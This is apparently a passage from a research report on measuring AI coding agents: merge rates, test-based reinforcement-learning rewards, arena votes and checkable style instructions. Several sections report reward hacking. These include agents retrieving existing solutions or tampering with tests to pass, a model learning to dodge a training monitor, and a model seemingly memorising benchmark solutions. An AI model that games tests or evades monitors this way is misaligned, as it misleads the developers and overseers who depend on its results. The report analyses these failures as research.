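| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Humans | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

Merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests a researcher counts. At first sight, Codex does better than people and Copilot much worse. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) leaves out pull requests that are still open, those on which nobody but the creator commented, and projects under certain licences. With these exclusions, Copilot's merge rate becomes 68%.

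METR gave every model the same issues and submitted each model's first attempt. In daily work, developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they can ask it for corrections or discard its code before anyone else sees it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that Codex may get more of the simple, well-defined tasks, which would raise its merge rate regardless of the quality of its code.

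A pull request can also be rejected for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests written by agents. They found a clear technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining third had no visible reason.

A merge also does not prove that anyone examined the code closely. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% had no visible request for revision or correction by a reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes meant to make programs faster. Projects merged 41% of those by agents and 80% of those by humans. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 18 improved performance, while nine made no significant difference or made it worse.

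Researchers can also follow the code after the merge. In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin differed clearly from humans in how often projects reverted (undid) their changes. His method searches later commits to the most-changed file for messages about a revert, so it may count reverts of unrelated work and miss code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counted follow-up fixes and found that the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged changes as for humans'. Both results can be true because a team can fix a faulty change without reverting it.

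The AIDev figures predate the models of late 2025 and 2026. More recent evidence comes from one software company, which in June 2025 set out to double merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Output per developer roughly doubled. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts did not become more common. Taken alone, these numbers would suggest that the company's reviewers had few complaints about AI-written code.

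But over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. He and colleagues point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic. They put more weight on the flat revert rate, which they read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that it doesn't capture maintainability problems. For instance, a team is unlikely to revert Program B, because it returns the right orders.

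## What happens when passing tests becomes the training goal

The maintainers in METR's study judged code from models that had finished training. Test results overstated the quality of that code, but anyone who knows this can allow for it. A company that uses the same tests as a training reward has a harder problem, because training changes the model in whatever way makes it pass more often. The model may write better code, or it may find other ways to pass.

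### Five passes, two of them wanted

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the training algorithm from the shop example. GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy line in a passing program as much as a good one.

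Suppose a model makes eight attempts and five pass. A developer who read those five would want only two. Of the other three, one duplicates existing code, one doesn't follow the project's conventions and one breaks a feature that no test covers. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about 0.77, and a failing one gets about −1.29. The last column of the table shows the advantages if the developer instead gave a reward of 1 to each program they wanted and 0 to the rest.

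| Attempts | Number | Advantage from tests | Advantage from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, wanted | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Pass, unwanted | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Fail | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives 0.72 and −1.21. Either way, solutions that pass get the same advantage whether or not they are what the developer wanted.

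If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result. On hard tasks, that weight can go to the passes least likely to be genuine. If the tests accept one wrong attempt in ten, about 91% of a model's passes are genuine when half of its attempts are right, but only about 17% are when 2% of its attempts are right. Some researchers propose leaving out the division, but the model then learns less from rare successes on hard problems.

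### Properties the tests ignore

Test-based training has two separate effects on code, both of which developers don't want. The first is that the reward pushes the model neither towards nor away from a property that no test checks. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of bug fixes, which range from repairs of the root cause to workarounds that suppress the symptom. If both pass, they earn the same pass/fail reward.

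Speed is easy to measure, so it shows the effect well. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained on correctness alone were no faster than a baseline. The share fell to 15.0% when training also rewarded speed, though the exact difference is uncertain because the comparison used a single random seed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a model trained on tests alone solved 43.5% of problems at the first attempt, but only 1.9% when its program also had to rank among the fastest tenth on a leaderboard. Few programs would meet that standard, but models trained with a speed requirement did better at every threshold.

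Code quality doesn't have to fall just because tests don't measure it. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. Companies also train such models in other ways, so the improvement may not come from training on tests. Leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in a benchmark built from real projects.

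An obvious remedy is to score the missing property as well. Kadam tried this by having models revise their programs to fix problems that an automatic code analyser flagged. This reduced the number of flagged problems more than picking the best of several programs did, but an AI judge rated the revised code lower for every model. The number of flagged problems had become a worse measure of quality because the models were revising their code to reduce it.

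### Goodhart's law and what it proves

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy (a measure that stands in for a goal) can break its connection with the goal.

The simplest problem is that selecting for high scores also selects lucky errors, such as the passing attempt that broke an untested feature. Optimisation can also reach extreme cases where the old relationship between passing tests and meeting developers' needs no longer holds. Program C is such a case, because hardly any human would submit it. Somebody may also change the measure directly, for instance by editing the tests, or another party with different goals may exploit it.

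The other effect of test-based training, reward hacking, follows from this argument: training favours attempts that pass without solving the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They compare policies, where a policy is a model's whole pattern of behaviour, including how often it writes each possible program. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

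J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward. In other words, the policy that scores better on the proxy is actually worse.

Suppose the shop's developer values Program A at 1, Program B at 0.6 because of its duplicated code, and a program that crashes at 0. One model writes A nine times out of ten and a program that crashes the tenth time. Another always writes B. Their average test scores are 0.9 and 1, but their average values to the developer are 0.9 and 0.6. The test reward is therefore hackable in this sense, although neither model ever produces a false pass.

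Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can mix its behaviours in any proportion, every proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. No realistic test suite meets either condition. But if only a finite set of policies is possible, useful unhackable proxies exist.

The theorem doesn't show that training will move a model from the better policy to the worse one, or how much worse the result would be. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether limited optimisation of a hackable proxy can be safe. The Qwen team cites their paper but goes further, calling reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation.

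*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it is worse than the starting policy. A test suite that sometimes favours B over A could easily count as unhackable by that definition. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. Further optimisation may stop helping or may do harm, and harm is more likely when extreme errors are relatively common.

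A company cannot predict from any of this what will happen with its own tests, so someone has to train models and check. Skalse and colleagues mention an earlier study that optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five, but none of the nine involved this kind of verifier.

### Rewarding ordinary mistakes

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how false passes affect training. He trained a small language model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or generated ones (about a hundred per task). The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on tasks kept out of training and graded by the stricter, generated kind of test, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other, and both had improved.

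About 48% of the false passes that earned a reward were confirmed as wrong programs, and the rest could not be confirmed as real bugs. False passes were as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong answers. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. Results were broadly similar for two other small models, but 400 training steps on short problems are weak evidence of how a large agent would behave in a real project.

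In their separate study of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 of 512 training tasks to check whether patches broke existing behaviour. Among patches that passed the original tests, from models trained without the new ones, about 19% failed the new tests, and that share stayed steady throughout training. Models trained with the new tests passed them only slightly more often, by 0.4 percentage points in one run and 1.8 in the other.

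Stronger tests can do more than this. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes two training runs on the same 4,889 tasks, whose original tests were too loose. The model scored 59.1 after 200 steps with strengthened tests, but no more than 55.5 in 350 steps with the original ones. Each set of tests was used in only one run, so chance may explain some of the difference. The SWE-Gym result may also have been weaker because its new tests caught only a quarter of the false passes in a sample.

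Models can also learn such mistakes from examples. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a collection used to train a coding model by imitation. In 19.4% of them, the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the human fix on a case the issue described.

### The Qwen team's monitoring experiment

An agent that can run commands and search for information has more ways to pass tests than a model that only writes a function. In June 2026 the Qwen team reported on training an agent based on its Qwen-Turbo model with tests as the reward. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access on tasks that didn't need it.

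*The Verification Horizon* describes an automatic review of the agent's attempts, including the commands it ran and the files it opened. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average. Only 4.32% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, but 72.34% of those passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. A reward based only on the final code therefore encourages the agent to retrieve existing solutions.

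The team then compared training with and without a monitor. The monitor searched the record of each attempt for signs of a shortcut, and the training software penalised flagged attempts. Periodically, an AI reviewer read samples of new attempts, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts.

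| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The bottom row is the sum of the two above it. About 42% of the unmonitored model's passes involved a flagged shortcut, yet its pass rate was higher both overall and on each of the three benchmarks. Anyone who looked only at test scores would have chosen the model that relied more on shortcuts. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean rate fell sharply even though the pass rate could remain high.

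This differs from the steady rate of false passes in the two studies by Zhang and by Zhang and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that training has more opportunity to reinforce a habit of looking up solutions, which works on thousands of tasks, than to reinforce taking advantage of a missing test, which usually helps with only one.

However, the monitor that gave the penalties also decided which passes were clean, so if the model learned a shortcut that the monitor missed, the table would count it as a clean pass. The clean score may also understate the unmonitored model's ability, because a flagged attempt counts as unsolved even if the model could have solved the task honestly. The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% shows that the model learned to avoid what the monitor detects. To find out how much of the 20-point rise in clean passes is real, someone would need to check the attempts with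 a method not used in training.

Learning shortcuts may also affect a model's behavior outside coding. *Auditing Reward Hackability* cites research in which models that learned reward hacking in coding environments later misbehaved in other kinds of tasks.

### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen team judges verifiers by three standards. Scalability means that a verifier is efficient enough to score the very large number of attempts made in training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the verdict reflects. Robustness means that the verdict stays reliable across varied inputs and as training pushes the model to exploit the verifier's errors.

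In the team's view, most existing methods meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and relatively robust but cover little of the developer's intent. AI judges are scalable and can consider more of that intent, but a model can learn to exploit them, for example by writing longer code. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive. The team's own experiment suggests that tests are less robust than this when an agent has shortcuts available.

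*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used formal proof as the reward instead. After training, the agent's patches passed the projects' withheld tests on 72.5% of issues kept out of training, up from 59.6%. An agent can cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what needs to be proved. The reward therefore gives a complete proof between 2 and 3 if the agent didn't cheat, and a partial one between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the agent altered the specification scores no more than 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores −2 or less.

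The Qwen team's broadest claim is that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since the model learns nothing more from a task once all eight attempts pass, even if a developer would want only two of the programs. The claim that a stronger model will eventually find ways to fool any fixed verifier has less support. The experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, but comparing it with a monitor that never changed would have been a better test. The evidence also comes from one company studying its own models. Other agents may take fewer or more shortcuts, depending on their abilities and how well their developers have closed off the training environment.

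Test-based rewards have also contributed to large gains in ability. Claude 2 solved about 2% of SWE-bench in 2023. By September 2026, according to Kadam, the leading system scored 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified. Other training methods contributed to this gain, and some models had seen the solutions. But even training on weak tests improved Zhang's models by a stricter standard. The monitored Qwen model, which had the higher clean score, also learned from tests, and the monitor penalised only some of the ways to pass them.

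## Asking developers to choose between two pieces of code

A test-based reward gives Program A, which reuses the shop's sorting helper, the same score as Program B, which copies the helper's code. A developer who sees both can pick the one they prefer. Several research groups and companies collect such choices, called pairwise votes, and use thousands of them to rank models. A vote can reflect anything the voter notices, including qualities nobody wrote down, so its value depends on what the voter looks at and for how long.

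### From a request to a ranking

A person types a request, and the platform picks two models to answer it. It shows both answers without the models' names, so the person can't favour a familiar brand. Once they choose an answer, the platform stores the result and reveals the names.

To turn votes into a ranking, most platforms use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model i a strength β_i and assumes that

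P(i beats j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j))

Suppose model i wins 60 of 100 votes against model j. Its odds of winning are 60/40, or 1.5. Under the formula these odds equal exp(β_i − β_j), so the difference in strength is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Leaderboards usually convert this to the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. One unit of strength is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and i leads j by about 70 points. With only 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no lead to a lead of about 140 points.

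The formula can compare two models that voters never saw side by side. If j also beats a third model k by 60 to 40, the two leads in strength add up to 0.81, and the formula predicts that i would win 69% of votes against k. A platform can therefore rank a hundred models without collecting votes on all 4,950 pairs. This assumes that one number per model is enough. If voters preferred i to j, j to k and k to i, no set of strengths could reproduce those preferences.

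With many models, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the analysts set one model's strength to zero. To estimate the margin of error, they draw a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and fit the strengths again. They typically repeat this a hundred times and measure the spread of the results.

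### Votes inside the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects votes from developers as they work. Its extension for the editor Visual Studio Code shows two completions at the cursor, one above the other. Users press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing if they like neither. In three months the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models, and 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes. Even if every vote covers two suggestions, users voted on only about one suggestion in 200. Because users vote by accepting a completion, the ranking comes only from cases where they found at least one good enough to accept.

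DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, followed closely by Codestral, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini last. This ranking was only weakly related to benchmark results. Chi and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 with three standard coding benchmarks. With Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window, it was 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding questions.

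Chi and colleagues think human votes probably capture something that benchmarks miss. They may be right, but Copilot Arena also used different tasks. Many benchmarks use contest-style problems, while only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena was algorithm design. Separating the two effects would require votes and test results for the same tasks. The comparison also covers only ten models, and a rank correlation among ten normally has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even the 0.62 could be due to chance.

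The type of task affected which model people preferred. Chi and colleagues split the votes in two in several ways and counted the pairs of models whose win rate differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two parts. Fourteen of the 45 pairs differed this much between algorithm design and front-end or back-end work, eight between shorter and longer surrounding code, and only three between Python and all other languages. One of the researchers told Carnegie Mellon University that people may keep everything in one big file, which DeepSeek's models handled better than smaller ones like Qwen.

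Some of these differences are noise, since each pair of models has about 258 votes on average and only about 46 of those are for algorithm design. But the subsets with the longest and shortest code were nearly as small and produced far fewer changes, so the effect of the task is probably real.

### Position, delay and length

Users of Copilot Arena chose the top completion 86% of the time. Chi and colleagues randomized the order, so this habit favored no model, but it makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose 72% of votes went to the top completion regardless of its content, and the other 28% depended on the code. The top completion would then win 72% plus half of 28%, which is 86%. In the fitted ranking, the best model beats the worst only about 55% of the time. Under this assumption, the best model would have won about 70% of the votes that depended on the code.

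That is an extreme reading. Users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine seconds to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues take the six seconds as a sign that users weren't pressing Tab automatically.

The extension also waited until both completions were ready before showing either, so that slow models wouldn't lose votes for being slow. Users who had to wait were less likely to accept either completion, so the extension picked fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

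Chi and colleagues then added delay and length to the Bradley-Terry formula as separate terms, a method known as style control. Each model's strength then measured how often it would win if its completions were as long and as fast as its rival's. Longer completions won more often. The effect of delay was smaller, and zero was within its margin of error. A few models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the top three and bottom two did not.

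### Letting voters run the code

A developer can read a few lines of code in seconds, but whole programs are harder to read. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they don't run it. In the paper's example, two models each write a website for a photo gallery. Both files look reasonable, but when the programs run, one displays an attractive grid of pictures and the other doesn't.

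Their platform runs each answer in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and shows the results only after both programs have finished. Voters can click through the application, edit the code and ask for changes. They then choose one answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The ranking treats "both bad" as a tie, so it doesn't distinguish two bad programs from two equally good ones.

Zhuo and colleagues collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses in five months. They also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. For the ranking, they kept only the 4,731 votes from conversations that lasted at least two turns and in which the code had run. The volunteers were told to take at least two turns, so this filter probably raised their share of the votes.

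OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B came last. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The order hardly changed when Zhuo and colleagues compared only programs in the same language or the same kind of sandbox. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes and 0.43 with the test-based benchmark BigCodeBench. So votes again correlated more strongly with other votes than with test results, though the difference was smaller than in Copilot Arena.

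When voters run the code, their votes become more like tests. A voter who looks only at the finished page of recent orders can't tell Program A from Program B. Voters could open the code and rate its maintainability separately, but the platform told every model to write a single self-contained file. These votes therefore can't measure how well a program fits into an existing project, and maintainers often reject code because it fits poorly.

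### Arena's boards in 2026

The largest public rankings come from Arena, formerly LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena. Its long-running coding board uses the coding questions from its general chat votes. Chi and colleagues found that only 40% of those questions contained any code to work on.

A second board, for web development, began as WebDev Arena, which ran two anonymous answers side by side. The software developer Simon Willison remarked in *WebDev Arena* that it was really a benchmark for React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular web tools. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, voters also saw applications with errors, so a model could lose the vote because of a visible fault. In November 2025, LMArena launched Code Arena, where models plan, build and debug a web application step by step (TestingCatalog, 2025).

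The web board has grown quickly. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) ranked 34 models in January using 95,449 votes. By 19 June, Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1654 points. Two weeks earlier, the highest score had been 1567 (Arena, 2026).

In September, Arena listed 127 models. One from OpenAI led with 1796 points, followed by one from Anthropic with 1764. A 32-point lead means the OpenAI model would win about 55% of votes between the two. Because their margins of error overlap, Arena gives each a possible rank of first or second. The third model, at 1688, would win about 35% of votes against the leader.

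Votes take time to arrive, so Arena (2026) introduced automatic scores in August to give new models a provisional rating. Arena was still adding models to its web board in late October, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Arena now evaluates coding agents using more than choices between two answers. Its *Coding Index* of 22 November 2026 draws on 1,064,228 sessions in which people gave agents their own tasks. Arena records whether the user approves the result, along with signals such as praise, complaints and failed commands. It also measures steerability, which is how often a model produces a satisfactory fix after a user corrects it.

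Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first on task completion alone, so the order depends on how much weight each signal gets. The order also leaves out cost, and a developer who pays the bill may well prefer a cheaper model with a lower score. The median task took Claude Fable 5.2 an hour and cost $33.11, compared with 17 minutes and $2.17 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks seventh.

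### Quick votes and hidden faults

In Copilot Arena, half of the votes came within seven seconds. In BigCodeArena, 72% of the sessions in which users tried out an interface lasted 30 seconds or less. Thirty seconds is enough to notice a broken button but hardly enough to find a bug that appears only with unusual input.

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether a closer look would change the votes. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again, without seeing the original votes and with up to ten minutes for each. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the original voters. Haste doesn't seem to have spoiled many votes, at least for faults that show up when someone uses the program.

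Security flaws often don't show up that way. Suppose the shop's order page works, but a customer can see other people's orders by changing the number in the web address. A voter who tries the page with one account wouldn't notice the flaw, and an expert who does the same for ten minutes might not either. Kadam's results suggest that working but insecure code is common. Neither arena study reports checking the winning programs for hidden flaws, so they don't show how often voters chose an insecure program over a safe one.

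Arena has started to measure some things that users may overlook. Its Alignment Index, dated 8 October in Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by agents. The index covers how an agent behaves during a task, but a program can contain a security hole even if the agent did none of these things.

### Presentation and selected variants

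Voters can also prefer an answer for the way it looks. Style control can correct for this, but only for features that somebody has measured, such as length. It can also correct too much. A longer completion may win because it looks more thorough, or because it handles an error that the shorter one doesn't. Style control removes the advantage in both cases because it can't distinguish them.

A company can deliberately exploit voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta had an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's chat leaderboard. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena wrote that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and changed its rules for companies that submit models.

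Another way to gain points is to submit many versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies do this privately, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that nobody has selected results this way. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Experiments on the real platform also showed gains, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

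The part of such a gain that comes from luck depends on the number of votes. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Most margins of error on the September web board are below 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most about 10. Luck alone would then lift the best of ten identical models by only about 15 points. To gain 100 points, a company would need versions that differ in how much voters like them.

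In that case the winning version's score reflects a real preference among voters. But the company found that version by searching for whatever wins votes, and it may lead because of something voters wouldn't value after a week of use. This is the selection problem in Goodhart's law again, with voters in place of tests. If the company then releases a different version, the score is for a model that developers can't use.

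### Who votes, and on what

Voters in an arena choose their own tasks, so the ranking depends on what they ask for. In BigCodeArena, 36.1% of the prompts concerned web design and 16.0% games, which suit a platform where people look at the result. The correlation between its ranking and WebDev Arena's was only 0.50, but it rose to 0.68 when Zhuo and colleagues used only BigCodeArena's votes on plain web pages. Arena now sorts its web prompts into categories, so a developer can look up the ranking for a particular kind of work. An advantage of free choice is that people keep bringing new requests, so a model can't score well by remembering published solutions, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified.

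The voters are also volunteers. Both research platforms advertised in open-source communities and offered free access to models instead of pay. To use Copilot Arena, developers had to switch off any other completion tool and let the extension send their current file to outside servers, which many companies would forbid for private code. Of BigCodeArena's 15 recruited experts, seven had a doctorate, but only four reported a year or more of experience with JavaScript or TypeScript, the main languages of web design.

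Developers who vote more also have more influence on the ranking. Copilot Arena's users cast about seven votes each on average, but someone who used it all day could cast far more than someone who tried it once. If front-end and back-end developers want different things from a model, the ranking weights each group's preferences by the number of votes it cast.

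## Turning preferences into instructions that can be checked

A vote records which of two programs a developer prefers, but not why. If the developer writes the reason down as an instruction, such as "keep lines under 80 characters", software may be able to check whether a model followed it. Such a check is about as easy to run as a test and gives the same result every time. Several research groups have therefore tried to write lists of checkable instructions that cover what developers want beyond correct behaviour.

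### Counting branches

Suppose the shop's developer asks for at most three branches per function, because code with many branches is hard to follow. The model writes this:

```
def status_text(order):
    if order.cancelled:
        return "Cancelled"
    elif order.delivered:
        return "Delivered"
    elif order.shipped:
        return "On its way"
    else:
        return "Being packed"
```

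A linter converts the text into a syntax tree, which stores each statement together with the statements nested inside it. It then finds every function in the tree and counts the branches inside each one. Astral's *too-many-branches (PLR0912)* documents this rule for Ruff, a linter for Python. The rule counts each `if`, `elif` and `else`, along with `for` loops and a few other constructs. The function above has four branches, so it exceeds a limit of three.

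Astral's own example improves a function that uses thirteen branches to match countries with their capitals by replacing the branches with a lookup table. But a model could also satisfy the rule by deleting the line `else:` and moving the last `return` to the left. The function would then have three branches and pass, though it would be no easier to read. Program C, with its canned answer for customer 17, also passes because it has only two branches. So a linter check can't replace tests, and a model can follow the wording of a rule without giving the developer what they wanted.

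### Thirty instructions for 31 models

The best-known attempt to build a benchmark from such checks is Vibe Checker, since renamed SWE-IF, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several US universities. They started with more than 800 Ruff rules and kept the most relevant and challenging ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "Vibe Checker" aims to rate AI code by human standards*. The result was 30 instructions about style, logic, documentation, error handling and the use of libraries. Ruff itself checks 27 of them, and many of the 30 have an adjustable setting, such as the maximum number of branches.

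The researchers added these instructions to two benchmarks that already had tests, one with 1,140 practical programming tasks and one with 1,055 contest-style problems. For each task, a language model picked five relevant instructions that didn't contradict each other. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of these choices and found nothing wrong. The models under test either received all the instructions at once or wrote a program first and then revised it for one instruction at a time.

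To measure the effect on correctness, let S₀ be the share of tasks on which a model passes the tests without extra instructions, and Sₖ the share with k instructions. Then

functional regression = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀

A fall from 50% to 47% is a regression of 6%. For the instructions themselves, let Iⱼ be 1 if the program follows instruction j and 0 if it doesn't. Each task gets two scores, which the researchers average over all tasks:

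score per instruction = (I₁ + … + Iₖ) / k

score per task = I₁ × … × Iₖ

A program that follows four of five instructions scores 0.8 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

### Why long lists of instructions fail

A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all five instructions in a set only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The measured scores are close to this prediction. The table shows Claude Opus 4's scores on the practical tasks, with all instructions given at once. The last column shows the predicted score, which is the score per instruction raised to the power of k, the number of instructions.

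| Instructions (k) | Score per instruction | Score per task | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 64.2% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 85.6% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 46.8% | 46.0% |

As the list of instructions grew, Claude Opus 4 hardly got worse at following any one of them, but it had more chances to miss one. No other model did better on the practical tasks with five instructions. GPT-5 led on the contest problems with 41%, close to the 39% predicted from its score per instruction.

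These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have difficulty following a whole list of instructions. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks in real projects, with constraints such as which files to change, which tools to use and what to report. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every constraint on only 19.0% of the tasks.

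Some kinds of instruction are much harder to follow than others. On the practical tasks, seven leading models followed nearly all instructions about error handling and libraries, but 52% to 81% of those about documentation. Documentation instructions often require a particular format throughout the program, and a single deviation fails the check. A developer who wanted helpful documentation might be satisfied with some of the documentation that fails.

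### What obedience costs

When models were given five instructions at once, their pass rates fell by an average of 5.85% on the practical tasks and 6.61% on the contest problems. They passed about 48% of the practical tasks without the instructions, so the drop there was roughly three percentage points. The pass rate did not fall for every model, contrary to The Decoder's report. Claude Opus 4, for example, passed slightly more practical tasks with five instructions than with none.

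Giving the instructions one at a time raised the share of tasks on which models followed all of them, by up to 4.5 percentage points on the practical tasks and around 8 on the contest problems. It also broke more code, with an average regression across models after five rounds of about 9.5% on the practical tasks and 9.9% on the contest problems. A likely reason is that each revision is another chance to break a working program.

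Some of the lost passes aren't the models' fault. One instruction is to replace Python's built-in `open` function with a newer way of opening files. Some tests substitute a fake version of `open` so that they don't need a real file. A program that follows the instruction bypasses the fake, looks for a file that doesn't exist and crashes. This is a false fail, and the researchers advise against using the instruction for such tasks.

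How much added instructions hurt performance also depends on what they demand. In *ANCHOR*, adding constraints raised task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and agent software, though it fell for some. Many of the constraints concern how the agent works rather than how the code looks, so they may interfere less with writing a correct program.

### Instructions and votes

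The Vibe Checker researchers also wanted to know whether instruction scores help explain which models people like. They used LMArena's coding ratings from September 2025, which rest on more than 800,000 votes, and compared them with a mixed score:

mixed score = α × instruction score + (1 − α) × test score

The instruction score comes from tasks with one added instruction, and the test score from tasks with none. The weight α in their mixture runs from 0 (tests only) to 1 (instructions only). For the practical tasks, the mixture matched the ratings best at α = 0.4 by Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and at α = 0.7 by Spearman's rank correlation. By both measures, the mixture matched the ratings better than either score alone.

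Anyone can recalculate the Pearson result from the published scores of the 30 rated models. The correlation with the ratings is about 0.66 for tests alone, 0.70 for instructions alone and 0.75 for the best mixture.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers chose α by trying many values against the same ratings they then used to judge the mixture. Since those values include 0 and 1, the best mixture cannot do worse than either score alone. A stricter test would choose α using some of the models and check it on the others.

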